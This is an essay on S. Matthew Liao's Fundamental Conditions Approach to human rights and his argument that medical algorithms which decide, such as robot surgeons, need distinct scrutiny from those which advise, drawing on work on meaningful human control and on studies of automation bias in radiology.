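# The Fundamental Conditions Approach to the ethics of algorithms: why algorithms that decide call for different scrutiny than algorithms that advise

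## Human rights as the fundamental conditions for a good life

The Fundamental Conditions Approach is a theory about what grounds human rights. It holds that people have human rights to the goods, capacities and options that they need, as human beings, to pursue a good life. The philosopher S. Matthew Liao set out the theory and defended it against its main rivals in *Human Rights as Fundamental Conditions for a Good Life* (2015). In 2023 he applied it to artificial intelligence in health care, distinguishing algorithms that help a person decide from algorithms that make decisions on their own, and argued that the second kind need distinct scrutiny. That conclusion relies on this theory of rights, which Liao developed to address quite different questions.

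Those questions go back to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the United Nations General Assembly adopted in December 1948 and many countries used as a model for their constitutions. Its rights range from life and liberty to paid holidays, and people have since claimed human rights to peace, to assisted suicide and, on behalf of children, to be loved. To tell which of these claims are genuine, Liao wanted what he calls a substantive account, one that lets us work out which human rights people have and why.

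Liao works in the older tradition, on which human rights are the rights that people have simply because they are human. John Rawls, Charles Beitz and Joseph Raz instead defend "political" conceptions, which define a human right by its role in international affairs, chiefly that of limiting a state's freedom to run its internal affairs without outside interference. Liao objects that knowing the role of human rights in world politics does not settle which rights belong on the list. This seems right as far as it goes, since a human right on Beitz's model protects an urgent individual interest, and somebody still has to work out which interests are urgent.

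### Basic activities and what people need for them

Liao holds that a good life is one spent pursuing certain valuable activities, which he calls basic. An activity is basic if it matters to human beings' lives as a whole simply because they are human. His examples are deep personal relationships (with a partner, friends, parents or children); knowledge of the world, oneself and other people; active pleasures such as creative work and play; and passive pleasures such as appreciating beauty.

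Liao does not count sunbathing as a basic activity, because a human life as a whole is typically no worse without it. He also excludes being a professional philosopher, which matters a great deal to his own life as a whole but which human beings in general can do without. Giving one's whole life to helping people in need is admirable, and may be the centre of a person's existence, but he excludes it too because it does not matter to every human life. An activity is therefore not basic just because it is morally worthy or important to a particular person.

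A good life must include some of the basic activities, but it need not include all of them. It also does not require great accomplishments such as curing cancer or climbing Everest, which belong to what Liao calls an excellent life. Liao's idea of a good life is closer to a minimally decent life.

He does not derive the list from anything deeper, so he relies on readers finding it plausible. It helps that others have arrived at similar lists. Cruft, Liao and Renzo (2015) report in *The Philosophical Foundations of Human Rights* that the legal philosopher John Finnis counts life, knowledge, play, aesthetic experience, friendship, practical reasonableness and religion among the basic human goods. The two lists largely overlap, but the obvious difference, religion, shows that drawing up such a list takes judgement.

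The fundamental conditions are what people need as human beings, rather than as particular individuals, to pursue the basic activities. Liao sorts them into goods, capacities and options. Fundamental goods are the resources that sustain the body, such as food, water and air. Fundamental capacities are the powers and abilities to think, to be motivated by facts, to know, to appreciate the worth of something, to develop relationships, to choose an act freely (which he calls liberty) and to control the direction of one's life (personal autonomy). Someone can have liberty but little personal autonomy if they choose freely among the acts available each day but have little control over where their life is going. Fundamental options are the social forms and institutions that people need to use their capacities, including the option to interact socially, to acquire further knowledge and to determine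 the direction of their lives.

Liao says that a person needs enough of each condition to pursue the basic activities, but he adds little about how much that is. When a society can secure only some of the conditions, he thinks the right choice depends on context but will probably have a determinate answer. This leaves a gap, because many medical treatments protect a person's health but reduce their control over daily life, and the theory has no ranking of the conditions that would settle such cases.

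### From a good life to rights

The argument that turns these conditions into rights is short:

1. Pursuing a good life is of fundamental importance to human beings. If anything is, this is.
2. Whoever attaches a certain importance to an end must attach the same importance to the essential means to it.
3. The fundamental conditions are the essential means to pursuing a good life, so having them is of fundamental importance too.
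4. Rights give powerful protection to the people who hold them.
5. It is therefore reasonable to think that human beings have rights to the fundamental conditions.

Liao illustrates the claim about means and ends with a cake. If we care about making one, we must care about the flour, water, sugar, eggs and raising agents, because we cannot make it without the essential ingredients. He thinks rights protect people in several ways. A right gives others a duty either to provide something or not to interfere. It typically keeps the holder's interest out of the ordinary weighing of total benefits, so gains to others do not override it unless their rights are also at stake. People with a right can also expect what it entitles them to without having to ask.

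Liao's argument is weakest where he infers from the importance of the conditions and the usefulness of rights that the rights exist. The fact that a protection would be very valuable to me doesn't yet show that anyone owes it to me. Liao words this step cautiously ("it seems reasonable"), and he openly assumes, without argument, that there can be positive rights, meaning rights to be given something as well as rights to be left alone. A libertarian who thinks that people only have rights against interference will reject this assumption. For anyone who already accepts rights to, say, basic education, the argument explains well why we have those rights and not others.

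### The test at work on the Universal Declaration

Under this theory, the test of a claimed human right is whether human beings as such need its object to pursue the basic activities, whatever else they need as individuals.

Under the Fundamental Conditions Approach, the right to a fair and public hearing (Article 10) counts as a human right because people who pursue relationships, knowledge and creative work will come into conflict, and they then need a guarantee of fair and equal treatment. Liao defends the presumption of innocence and equal protection before the law in the same way. Freedom of expression, thought, religion and association also counts because nobody can freely choose which basic activities to pursue without these freedoms.

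The right to periodic holidays with pay (Article 24) does not qualify as a human right on this approach. Everyone needs some rest and leisure, so time off is a fundamental condition, but people can pursue the basic activities on unpaid holidays. Liao argues that workers too poor to stop working have a human right to a minimum of welfare assistance, which is different from a right to holiday pay. A country may still have good reasons of justice or equality to create a legal right to paid holidays.

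Carl Wellman, as Cruft and colleagues note, wrote that almost everyone has regarded the right to paid holidays as suspect, though Jeremy Waldron has defended it strongly. Liao's own argument elsewhere in the same chapter also weakens his verdict on this right. Raz had objected that a right to elementary education cannot belong to people simply as human beings, since it makes no sense for cave dwellers. Liao answers by separating the aim of a right from its object, the means to that aim. The aim, that people acquire the knowledge they need to function in their circumstances, holds at all times, but the object may be free schooling in one society and instruction in hunting in another. A defender of Article 24 can then say that rest is the aim and that, in an economy of wage labour, paid leave is the object. To exclude paid holidays, Liao has to show that welfare assistance would secure rest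 equally well. Perhaps it would, but that is a question about economies that reflection on human nature cannot answer.

### Griffin on agency, Nussbaum on capabilities

The philosopher James Griffin grounds human rights in agency alone, meaning people's ability to form an idea of a worthwhile life and pursue it. On his account, human rights protect people's choice of such a life, their liberty to pursue it, and the minimum education and material provision they need to do so. Liao agrees that these things matter but argues that other things matter too, using torture as the test case.

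Griffin holds that torture violates a human right because it breaks the victim's will. He argues that great pain cannot be the reason, because a callous spouse may cause more suffering over the years than a short spell of torture without violating a human right. A painless truth drug that extracts a prisoner's secrets, on the other hand, does violate one. Liao replies that a large sum of money might get you to eat worms against your resolve, and nobody would call this a human rights violation. Griffin could fairly answer that you were free to refuse the money. Liao's stronger example is torture for its own sake, where the torturer wants no confession and is not trying to bend anyone's will. One could insist that extreme pain destroys agency whatever the torturer's aim, but it would be odd to call that the main thing wrong with such torture.

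Liao observes that the suffering partner in the callous marriage can typically leave, whereas the torture victim cannot. When the partner cannot leave, as in some forced marriages, he holds that there is a human rights violation even if the other spouse is loving. The moral importance of being able to leave is also relevant to algorithms.

Griffin also worries that if we had rights to everything a good life requires, talk of rights would be redundant. If sailing is my passion, I may need a yacht to live well, but I have no human right to one. Liao agrees, and his test excludes the yacht because human beings as such do not need one. He adds that Griffin needs the same test, since learning to sail is a matter of agency, yet nobody has a human right to sailing lessons.

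Martha Nussbaum's account is closer to Liao's. She bases human rights on ten central capabilities, including life, bodily health, affiliation, play and control over one's environment. A capability is a real opportunity to do or be something, rather than actually doing or being it. Someone who hands over money at gunpoint and someone who gives it away freely do the same thing, but only the free giver could have done otherwise. Liao objects that many human rights are not opportunities people may take or leave, since nobody can choose to have an unfair trial or to be presumed guilty. Nussbaum concedes that dignity is an exception, and that for children the proper goal is often actual health or education, not just the opportunity for it. She explains the exception for children by their need to develop adult capabilities, but Liao replies that children dying of cancer, who will not live to develop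 them, also have rights.

These are good points against opportunity as the sole basis of human rights, but it is less clear that Liao's own account does better on the first. Everyone's need for a fair trial is a reason to guarantee one to everyone, but it does not by itself explain why nobody may give it up.

### Cruft's objection

Rowan Cruft replies to Liao in *Philosophical Foundations of Human Rights* (2015), which the two edited with Massimo Renzo. Belic (2016) summarises the objection in a review of the volume. If human rights are necessary for a good life, then people whose rights are violated cannot have good lives, which Cruft regards as a form of liberal imperialism. A tight link between rights and a good life would also mean that people without a good life have no human rights. Cruft and colleagues raise a historical version of the worry against several theories. Most people in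 history may have lacked a vote or freedom of religion, and it is unsettling to conclude that most human lives were not even minimally decent.

Cruft (2015), in *From a Good Life to Human Rights*, defends the prospects of accounts that ground human rights in a good life, but insists that respect for human rights does not guarantee well-being. Liao agrees, writing that no condition can guarantee a good life. Liao's account also avoids the objection that people lose their rights when their lives go badly. He grounds rights in the importance of pursuing a good life, which is as important for someone whose life is going badly as for anyone else.

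The objection about necessity is harder to answer. Liao replies that a person can live well by pursuing only some of the basic activities, and that the conditions are meant to give people an adequate range, some of which a given individual may never use. A woman without religious freedom may therefore still have love, knowledge and music, and a good life. This reply is sensible, but it fits poorly with the cake analogy. If each condition is like flour, a person who lacks one cannot have a good life, and Cruft is right. If the conditions are more like the contents of a well-stocked kitchen, Cruft's conclusion no longer follows, but nor does it follow that each item is as important as the cake. Liao sometimes writes as though each condition were like flour. He claims, for example, that people cannot pursue the basic activities without a guarantee of personal security, but many people in dangerous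 times and places plainly have pursued them.

I suspect most readers of the chapter would agree that the best repair is to read the conditions as what people need in order to pursue a good life securely. Someone who never goes to court never uses the right to a fair hearing, but everyone is vulnerable without it. Liao comes close to this reading when he says that the unused conditions become important if a person changes their mind about how to live. The argument then rests on a more modest premise, that the secure pursuit of a good life is important enough to protect with rights, but this premise still seems strong enough to support the argument.

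A further objection, which Simpson (2021) attributes to Cruft in *Minimalism, Determinacy, and Human Rights*, is that Liao's careful formulation commits him to a controversial value pluralism, the view that there are several basic values which do not reduce to one. It seems Liao can accept this, since his list of basic activities is already plural. Cruft's own proposal, in *Human Rights as Individualistically Justified* (2015), avoids any list. On this proposal, a human right is one that rests primarily on what it does for its holder, whether or not it serves anybody else. Your right not to be dismembered qualifies, but your right to your pen does not, because it rests on the benefits to everyone of a system of property. The proposal is elegant, but for practical purposes it leaves open which features of a person are important enough to ground a right, a question Liao's list answers.

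### From human rights to principles for AI

Liao (2016), in *Health (care) and human rights*, had already used the theory to justify a human right to health care. He turned to AI because he saw too many ethical frameworks for it. By 2023, companies, government agencies, universities and intergovernmental bodies had issued more than 80. Many borrow the four principles of biomedical ethics: respect for personal autonomy, doing good, avoiding harm, and justice. Many also include transparency, explainability and trust. Some organisations add their own recommendations, such as Microsoft's "inclusiveness".

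Liao objected that these documents mostly lacked justification for their recommendations, leaving it unclear why these were chosen over others, which ones a developer should follow, and how to follow them. Critics had begun to suspect companies of "ethics washing", or advertising principles for the sake of public relations and perhaps to delay regulation. Liao thought a theory that can sort genuine human rights from spurious ones might do the same for principles of AI ethics.

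Informed consent easily passes the test. Personal autonomy is a fundamental capacity, and patients in an AI-assisted clinic cannot control the direction of their lives unless they understand a tool's risks and benefits and use it voluntarily. Liao concludes that patients have a right to enough information and time to decide whether to use a health application, and to decide without coercion or exploitation. The right to enough time matters because some algorithms act faster than anyone can deliberate.

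The principle of avoiding harm passes too. Harm from a health application undermines a patient's ability to pursue the basic activities, so patients have a right not to be harmed in this way unnecessarily, and companies and researchers should do whatever they can to minimise the risk. All medicine involves some risk, so this right depends on which harms count as unnecessary, but Liao gives no measure of how much risk is too much.

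Liao's example of a principle that fails his test is "value alignment", as recommended by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation. The institute says that designers of highly independent AI systems should align the systems' goals and behaviour with human values. Liao takes advocates to want AI systems to learn the correct values by observing how people behave. But people's values vary widely and only some are good. Many people see Mother Teresa as a moral exemplar, while others would choose a racist, and nobody should build a system to match the values of those who would choose the racist. Liao proposes instead that designers make AI systems whose goals and behaviour respect persons as ends in themselves. This principle passes his test because, if others did not have to respect our moral status, they would be free to use us as mere means to their own ends, and we would lose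 the control we need to direct our own lives.

The criticism applies more to one way of pursuing alignment, learning from observed behaviour, than to the recommendation itself. People who speak of "correct" values already accept that some values should be left out. Respect for persons is also no easier to build into a machine, because a designer would have to specify it and would meet the same disagreements about what it requires. Liao's version does give a reason for including respect for persons among the principles, which an appeal to "human values" alone does not.

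Most of the familiar principles pass the test, and the test is useful because it identifies reasons for them that we can apply to cases a framework's writers did not have in mind. If consent matters because people need control over the direction of their lives, we can ask what happens to that control when an algorithm's output takes effect without a human deciding the individual case.

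## Liao's argument that algorithms which decide need distinct scrutiny

Liao treats advising and deciding as two ends of a spectrum. His example of advising is an algorithm that suggests a diagnosis, which a physician can use or ignore, and his example of deciding is a robot surgeon that performs surgery without any human input or control.

He explains why the difference matters in only a few sentences. Spelled out, his argument has five steps:

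1. People have human rights to the fundamental conditions, and therefore a right not to face undue risks of harm.
2. When an algorithm only advises, we control how it is used. We can decline its output if it conflicts with our preferences, or if we believe that following it would harm someone or violate their rights.
3. When an algorithm decides, we may no longer be fully in control of it after deployment.
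4. It may then go against our preferences, or harm people and violate their rights, without our being able to stop it.
5. Algorithms that decide therefore need distinct scrutiny.

Liao doesn't explain how step 5 follows from step 4. Many risky products are hard to stop once they are in use, and it isn't obvious why that calls for a different sort of examination. The most plausible explanation is that people have fewer chances to catch a mistake when an algorithm decides. An advising algorithm is tested before use, and a doctor then judges its advice in each case. Without the doctor's judgement, testing has to cover whatever the doctor would have noticed. The developer of a diagnostic aid can say with some justification that doctors will spot the unusual cases, but the developer of a robot surgeon has to know what those cases are and what the robot does when it meets one.

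On this reading, "distinct" scrutiny involves different questions but need not be stricter overall. Liao does not set out a full procedure, though he recommends that developers lock most such algorithms for now.

Liao also does not call for a ban on robot surgeons or say that a human must approve each cut. His own theory would make a ban hard to defend, because he holds that people have a right to health care, and a machine that operated safely where surgeons are scarce would help to fulfil that right.

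### Inside or outside the body

Liao combines this spectrum with another, which runs from algorithms that work inside the human body to algorithms that work outside it. The result is four types:

| | Advises a human who decides | Makes its own decisions |
|---|---|---|
| **Inside the body** | Type III: sensors in the body that monitor biological processes and send the readings to physicians | Type I: next-generation brain-computer interfaces (devices that link the brain to a computer); smart pills |
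| **Outside the body** | Type IV: radiology assistants | Type II: next-generation robot surgeons and robot caretakers |

Algorithms that work inside the body raise two additional concerns. The first is basic health, which Liao defines as the adequate functioning of the parts of the body we need for capacities such as thinking. A smart pill that chooses which drug to release and when could release the wrong drug, or the right one at the wrong time. The second is bodily integrity, or control over one's own body, because someone has to put the device inside the body.

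In a footnote, Liao says that as far as he can tell none of these concerns applies to algorithms that work outside the body and only advise, though he adds that other ethical considerations may. The exemption relies entirely on step 2, the claim that whoever receives the advice can decline it. He does not take up the empirical question of whether doctors do reject bad advice.

The distinction between deciding and advising is also less sharp than the table makes it look. Dowding and Taylor (2024), in *Algorithmic Decision-Making, Agency Costs, and Institution-Based Trust*, use three categories. Humans are "in the loop" when the algorithm recommends and a person decides, "on the loop" when the algorithm decides but a person can override it, and "out of the loop" when nobody can override it case by case. Liao's argument applies most clearly when humans are out of the loop. When they are on the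 loop, how well it applies depends on whether the person watching has enough time and information to step in.

### A robot surgeon and a radiology assistant

Suppose an algorithm that advises radiologists marks a tumour on a lung scan as harmless. The radiologist looks at the same scan and may disagree. Even if she agrees, nothing has yet been done to the patient, and another doctor may notice the mistake weeks later, though it could still be fatal. A robot surgeon that mistakes the bile duct for an artery might cut it within seconds, while the patient is unconscious.

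The example makes Liao's case look stronger than the difference between advising and deciding alone would. The robot acts quickly on a patient who cannot object, and its actions are hard to undo. An algorithm that books follow-up appointments without asking anyone also decides, but it has none of these features, and a wrong booking is easy to change. The need for scrutiny should therefore depend on speed and reversibility as well as on who decides.

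Surgical robots that operate without human control are still confined to the laboratory. *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots* (Lee, Baker and colleagues, 2024) classifies the robots cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration from 2015 to 2023 by how much they do alone. According to the review *Artificial Intelligence in Oncologic Thoracic Surgery*, 86% of cleared robots are at the lowest level, where the surgeon keeps complete control, and 6% can carry out whole tasks while a surgeon watches. A senior surgeon also directed the humanoid robots from a console in the two operations on live pigs reported in *In vivo feasibility study of humanoid robots in surgery* (2026).

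Experimental robots do more. In an interview for Science Friday's *A Robot Performed Surgery All By Itself* (2025), Axel Krieger of Johns Hopkins University described a robot that clipped and cut the artery and bile duct in eight consecutive gallbladder operations on pig cadavers, without human intervention. Yee, Oh and colleagues (2026) report in *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution* that their robot removed the appendix in three of four live rabbits. The surgeon positioned the instruments, pressed a key to tell the robot which phase the operation had reached, and could take control at any moment. The robot needed the keypresses because its estimate of the phase matched the surgeon's only 24.6% of the time. In the fourth rabbit, a safety limit on the arm's joints halted the robot before it could act, and the team finished by hand. Autonomous surgery has barely moved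 beyond academic research, according to *Occupancy Network-Guided Autonomous Robotic Partial Nephrectomy* (2026).

Gumbs, Croner and Couffinhal (2026), in *Surgery 4.0*, see this as less new, pointing out that lasers already reshape the cornea, and robots already mill bone for implants, in programmed sequences that the surgeon supervises but does not perform. These machines act on their own, but in Liao's sense they do not decide, because the surgeon has already chosen the settings or approved the plan for the particular patient.

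The pacemaker is a more telling example from Gumbs and colleagues. It senses the heartbeat and acts on it for years with no clinician involved, so it belongs with Liao's smart pills. Medicine has therefore already accepted some algorithms that decide. Gumbs and colleagues reach a conclusion close to Liao's. They think medicine should settle openly how much each device may do alone and how to validate it, rather than prohibit such devices.

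### We choose whether to deploy

One might object that a robot surgeon operates only if people decide that it should. A hospital buys it, a surgeon switches it on, and the patient agrees to the operation. If each of them can refuse, it is odd to say that they have lost control.

Choosing in advance can even be a good way to exercise control. Dowding and Taylor give the example of someone who wants to watch more classic films and sets a streaming service to favour them. She gives up some choices each evening to follow a preference she cares about more.

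The best reply is that a choice made in advance gives control only over what the person choosing could foresee. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, consider this point for weapons that select their own targets. Roorda had proposed that commanders keep enough control over such a weapon if they follow proper targeting procedures before launching it, even when no operator takes part in the attack. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that control can come before the act, but they doubt that present procedures are enough. A commander would have to judge, among other things, how the weapon will behave in a particular place, whether the enemy could take over its software and whether anyone could switch it off in time.

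A surgeon has an easier task because she has one patient in a prepared room, but she still has to know how the robot will respond to unusual anatomy. Krieger says anatomy varies even between healthy pigs.

The objection is right that people do not lose control by deploying an algorithm. They exercise it earlier, and it is only as good as their knowledge at that time. This weakens step 3 for a narrow device whose behaviour experts understand well, such as an eye laser. For a robot that learned surgery from examples, it is a reason to scrutinise the robot closely before anyone switches it on, as Liao recommends.

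### Surgeons also cause harm that nobody can stop

It may seem unfair to single out machines, because a patient under anaesthetic cannot stop a human surgeon either, and a scalpel can slip faster than a colleague can react.

Dowding and Taylor generalize this objection by treating the use of algorithms as a case of what economists call the principal-agent problem. A person (the principal) hands a task to someone who knows more or sees more (the agent), and cannot fully check what the agent does. A car owner, for example, usually can't tell whether a repair was necessary. Someone who could monitor the mechanic perfectly might as well do the job herself. On this view, delegating anything involves some loss of control.

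This shows that harm which nobody can stop is not peculiar to algorithms. But we already apply distinct scrutiny to surgeons, who must train for years and hold a licence they can lose. Surgical textbooks also affect what happens to patients, but nobody licenses them, because a surgeon decides how to use them. Applying the same distinction to algorithms leads to Liao's conclusion. Gumbs and colleagues mention a similar proposal in the medical journal *JAMA*, that regulators should license autonomous clinical AI and keep reassessing it instead of approving it once as a device.

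The scrutiny could not simply copy what we do for surgeons, because an algorithm is in some ways easier to examine. Dowding and Taylor note that trusted auditors can inspect its code and data in a way that nobody can inspect another person's thoughts, although even experts cannot make sense of the most complex models. Testers can also run the same algorithm on thousands of cases before anyone uses it on a patient.

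In other ways it is harder. A flaw in one surgeon's technique affects only that surgeon's patients, while a flaw in an algorithm can affect patients at every hospital that installs it. A surgeon who meets something strange can also stop and call a colleague. The Johns Hopkins robot can correct itself when a clip misses the artery, but Krieger explains that his team had to predict such slips and add them to the training data by hand. It is much less clear what such a robot would do after a mistake that nobody predicted.

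### Who "we" are

Liao writes that "we" remain in control of algorithms that advise, and that algorithms which decide may harm "others" without our being able to stop them. In a hospital, "we" could be the clinician, the person operating the machine or the patient, and step 2 is not equally true of each. A radiologist can ignore the radiology assistant, but the patient usually can't, and may not know that the hospital uses one. To the patient, a decision the radiologist makes with software may look much the same as one that software makes alone.

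Dowding and Taylor distinguish harms to users who had at least some say in whether to adopt the algorithm from harms to people who played no part in that choice, such as the people a police force targets when it relies on biased crime data. Liao's step 2 gives users a way to protect themselves, but it does not directly help the people on whom they use the algorithm, whose rights his theory is supposed to protect.

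Liao's best reply is that one person's control can protect another. The surgeon's ability to stop the robot protects the anaesthetised patient because the surgeon has a duty to the patient and is in the room. This seems right, but it adds a condition to step 2. The person who can decline the algorithm's output must also have the knowledge and the motive to do so on behalf of whoever it would harm.

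That condition makes the exemption for outside advice look too generous. Liao describes an algorithm that US hospitals used to determine which patients should get extra care. It measured a patient's need by the cost of their past care. Because less money had often been spent on Black patients, it rated them as healthier than white patients who were equally sick. An algorithm like this could do the same damage even if it only advised staff, as long as they had no reason to doubt its ratings. Liao could answer that this is a problem of bias, one of the "other" considerations his footnote allows for. But it is also a problem of control, because the patients who lost out could not decline the rating.

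### Whether the argument needs the theory

Anyone who thinks that doctors should avoid harm and obtain consent will agree, without relying on a theory of the good life, that a robot surgeon needs careful testing. The argument uses that theory only at step 1, and a defender of the ordinary principles of medical ethics already accepts something very close to that step. Steps 2 to 4 are claims about who can stop what, and their truth doesn't depend on what grounds human rights.

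Liao is right that such principles need a justification, but that does not make his theory necessary for this conclusion. His stronger reply is that gains to others do not normally override a right. Suppose a hospital could treat many more people by letting a poorly tested robot operate on a few. The total benefits might outweigh the harms, but the right of the few not to face undue risk would normally rule out the plan.

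Liao's theory leaves open when a risk is undue, so it still contributes little to the verdict on robot surgeons. This does not weaken his practical conclusion, which people who reject his account of human rights can still accept.

### Meaningful human control

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven reach a similar concern by starting from responsibility. They ask what it takes for a person to control a machine that acts with little supervision. The phrase "meaningful human control" came from the debate about autonomous weapons, where many governments and campaigners agreed that humans must keep such control but had no detailed account of what it was.

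Their account adapts a theory of moral responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. On that theory, people are responsible for an action when the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. A person with severe agoraphobia may see good reason to go out and help a stranger in the street and still be unable to do it. The fear has cut the link between reasons and behaviour, so the person lacks the relevant control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven turn this into two conditions for machines:

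- **Tracking.** The system must respond to the moral reasons of the relevant people, and to the relevant facts around it, and it must do so across a good range of circumstances.
- **Tracing.** At least one person who designs or uses the system must be able to understand what it can do and what effects it may have, and must also understand that others may rightly hold them to account for those effects.

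They illustrate tracking with software that learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. It did very well on those photographs, but researchers found that it was relying on snow, which appeared in most of the wolf pictures. It would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. A surgical robot could have the same fault. It might find the artery in every test by a feature that happens to accompany arteries in healthy animals, and then fail in a diseased patient.

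Tracing can fail even when everyone involved is competent and means well. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume the commanders are responsible for its use, and commanders who accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon, so nobody both understands the weapon and feels responsible for it. The same gap could arise between a robot's manufacturer and a surgical team.

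On this account, having a human in the loop is not enough. Someone who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on takes part in the process without controlling it. The same would be true of a radiologist who accepted every suggestion by reflex, although Liao's table would still list the software as advice. An eye surgeon who has set the laser and understands it, however, can be in control without guiding the beam. Liao's division between advising and deciding is easier to apply than a test of the quality of control, but he cares about that quality, so it seems best to treat the division as a rough guide to it.

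The rabbit operations show how a person can make up for a machine's weakness. The robot could not reliably detect which phase of the operation it had reached, which is a failure of tracking. The surgeon supplied that information and understood the system well enough to take back control. A surgeon who only watched the same robot would have had much less control.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven add that designers can improve control by changing the machine's surroundings, for example by giving self-driving cars separate lanes so that they never meet cyclists. Liao similarly considers letting a robot surgeon perform only tasks it does very accurately, such as incisions or suturing. He doubts that this will work widely in medicine, because processes in a living body change constantly.

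The account of meaningful control requires only that the reasons be human ones and does not specify whose reasons should count. A weapon that carries out an unlawful attack for its commander can satisfy both conditions. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept this, since they regard meaningful control as necessary but not sufficient for a good system. In a hospital, a robot that responded perfectly to the management's wish to save money might also pass. Liao's theory can fill this gap, because it includes the patient's health, body and personal autonomy among the reasons to which the robot and the people around it must respond. His argument in turn contains little about responsibility, and benefits from an account of who must answer for a machine's mistakes.

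### Control as a means and as an end

For most of the argument, Liao treats control as a means of stopping algorithms that might hurt someone. If that were its only value, control would be worth keeping only where it prevents harm, and sometimes it doesn't. Dowding and Taylor cite a study by Kleinberg and Verschuere in which software detected deceptive statements more accurately than people did, and letting people overrule it made the results worse. They also cite work on suspected skin cancers in which software outperformed dermatologists, but the two together did better still. So whether human control prevents harm has to be settled task by task.

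Step 4 also contains a different worry, that an algorithm may go against our preferences. Imagine a singer with a small growth near her vocal cords, who would rather accept some risk of cancer than risk her voice. If a machine operated on her to give her the longest life, it might succeed, and a doctor looking only at her health would find no harm, but the machine would still have taken a decision that belonged to her. On Liao's theory, this matters because personal autonomy is a fundamental capacity, which people need to pursue a good life. Control is therefore still a means here, but the value of control does not depend on preventing injury, and it remains when the machine is more accurate than any doctor.

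Nyholm (2023), in *A new control problem?*, warns against assuming that more control is always better. Controlling another person is ethically problematic, whereas some other forms of control, such as self-control, are good and perhaps good in themselves. A patient's control over what happens to her own body seems close to self-control. A surgeon's control over a robot's arm, however, is valuable for what it does for the patient, and it would be strange to insist on it if it made operations more dangerous.

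We can test this by imagining that a robot surgeon makes fewer mistakes than any human, and that surgeons who interrupt it usually make things worse. A patient who knows this chooses the robot, which nobody can stop once it starts. She seems to have lost nothing, since she has exercised the same control as someone who picks a good human surgeon. If the hospital used the robot without telling her, she would have a serious complaint even after a perfect operation.

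One objection comes from the debate on weapons, where the Holy See and others have held that it is wrong in principle to let a machine control the life and death of a human being, however advanced it is. That view is more persuasive for weapons than for surgery, because the target of a weapon never agreed to it and the machine is not acting for the target's benefit. If the two cases do differ in this way, hospitals could give up the safeguard of being able to interrupt a robot mid-operation once the evidence about the robot was good enough, but they would still need to ask for the patient's consent.

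## Advice to doctors who read scans

Liao exempts algorithms that advise from outside the body because whoever receives the advice can decline it. Radiology is the natural place to test that premise because the radiology assistant is Liao's example of such an algorithm, and researchers have measured what radiologists do with bad advice and how patients fare when radiologists and algorithms work together.

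### What the radiologist sees

In European screening programmes, two radiologists normally read each mammogram, an X-ray of the breast. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or to reading supported by a commercial algorithm, Transpara.

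The algorithm gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10, scaled so that about a tenth of examinations should get each score. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. Radiologists could see the score from the start, both in the list of waiting cases and beside the images. For scores of 8 and above, the algorithm also marked suspicious areas, but the software hid these marks until radiologists switched them on, which they had instructions to do only at the end of their reading.

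The radiologists then either cleared the woman or recalled her for further tests, and they could take a difficult case to a meeting where two radiologists decided together. They could override the algorithm without any special procedure, by clearing a woman with a high score or recalling one with a low score. The only exception was the roughly 1% of examinations with the highest scores, where they were instructed to recall the woman unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

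Even so, radiologists recalled only 38.9% of the women in that top group. This is good evidence for Liao's premise because it comes from a working screening programme. It shows that radiologists were willing to disagree with the algorithm, but not that they were always right.

Hernström and colleagues also wanted the design to create what they call a "beneficial bias". A radiologist who knows that cancer is rare among low scores should raise fewer false alarms there, and one who knows that it is more common among high scores should miss fewer cancers. The score was meant to change how the radiologist looked at the images. Advice of this kind is hard to decline, because the score has already influenced her opinion by the time she can compare the two.

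According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, radiologists in another trial, ScreenTrustCAD, read the images without seeing the algorithm's results. If the algorithm scored an examination above a set level, the examination went to the joint meeting even when neither radiologist had flagged it.

### Experiments with wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence shows that it is wrong. It can lead doctors to follow incorrect advice (errors of commission) or fail to act because nothing prompted them to (errors of omission). *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* draws this distinction and adds that heavy workloads and time pressure make automation bias more likely, and that no known measure reliably removes it.

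*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of the field, examines a well-known radiology experiment by Dratsch and colleagues (2023). Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on the standard scale of suspicion. They saw suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product but that the researchers had made up. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell by almost half among the most experienced readers and by much more among the inexperienced.

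A later study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, looked at false alarms. Nine readers examined 20 scans of brain arteries, once with an algorithm's findings and once without. When the algorithm wrongly reported an aneurysm (a bulge in an artery wall), inexperienced readers became much less likely to rate the scan as unremarkable, while very experienced readers' ratings did not change.

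| Reader's experience | Mammograms rated correctly, with correct and with wrong suggestions | Brain scans rated unremarkable, without the algorithm and with its false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 79.7% and 19.8% | 63.3% and 23.3% |
| Moderate | 81.3% and 24.8% | 60.0% and 46.7% |
| High | 82.3% and 45.5% | 63.3% and 63.3% |

The two experiments gave different results on whether long experience protects a reader completely, and neither is enough to settle the question. Each figure for the brain scans rests on only 30 readings. The mammography suggestions were wrong far more often than those of any product in clinical use, and no patient's care depended on the answers. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a randomised simulation with 20 trainee radiologists, also suggests that experience offers some protection. Wrong risk estimates affected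 senior trainees much less than junior ones, although the trainees judged written descriptions rather than images.

Errors of omission are a greater difficulty for Liao. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten readers from the British breast-screening service examined 60 mammograms with and without an algorithm. On the cancers the algorithm missed, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% alone to 39% with the algorithm. The study was small and included unusually many of the algorithm's mistakes. Still, Liao imagines a doctor who receives bad advice and rejects it, whereas for these cancers the readers saw only unmarked scans.

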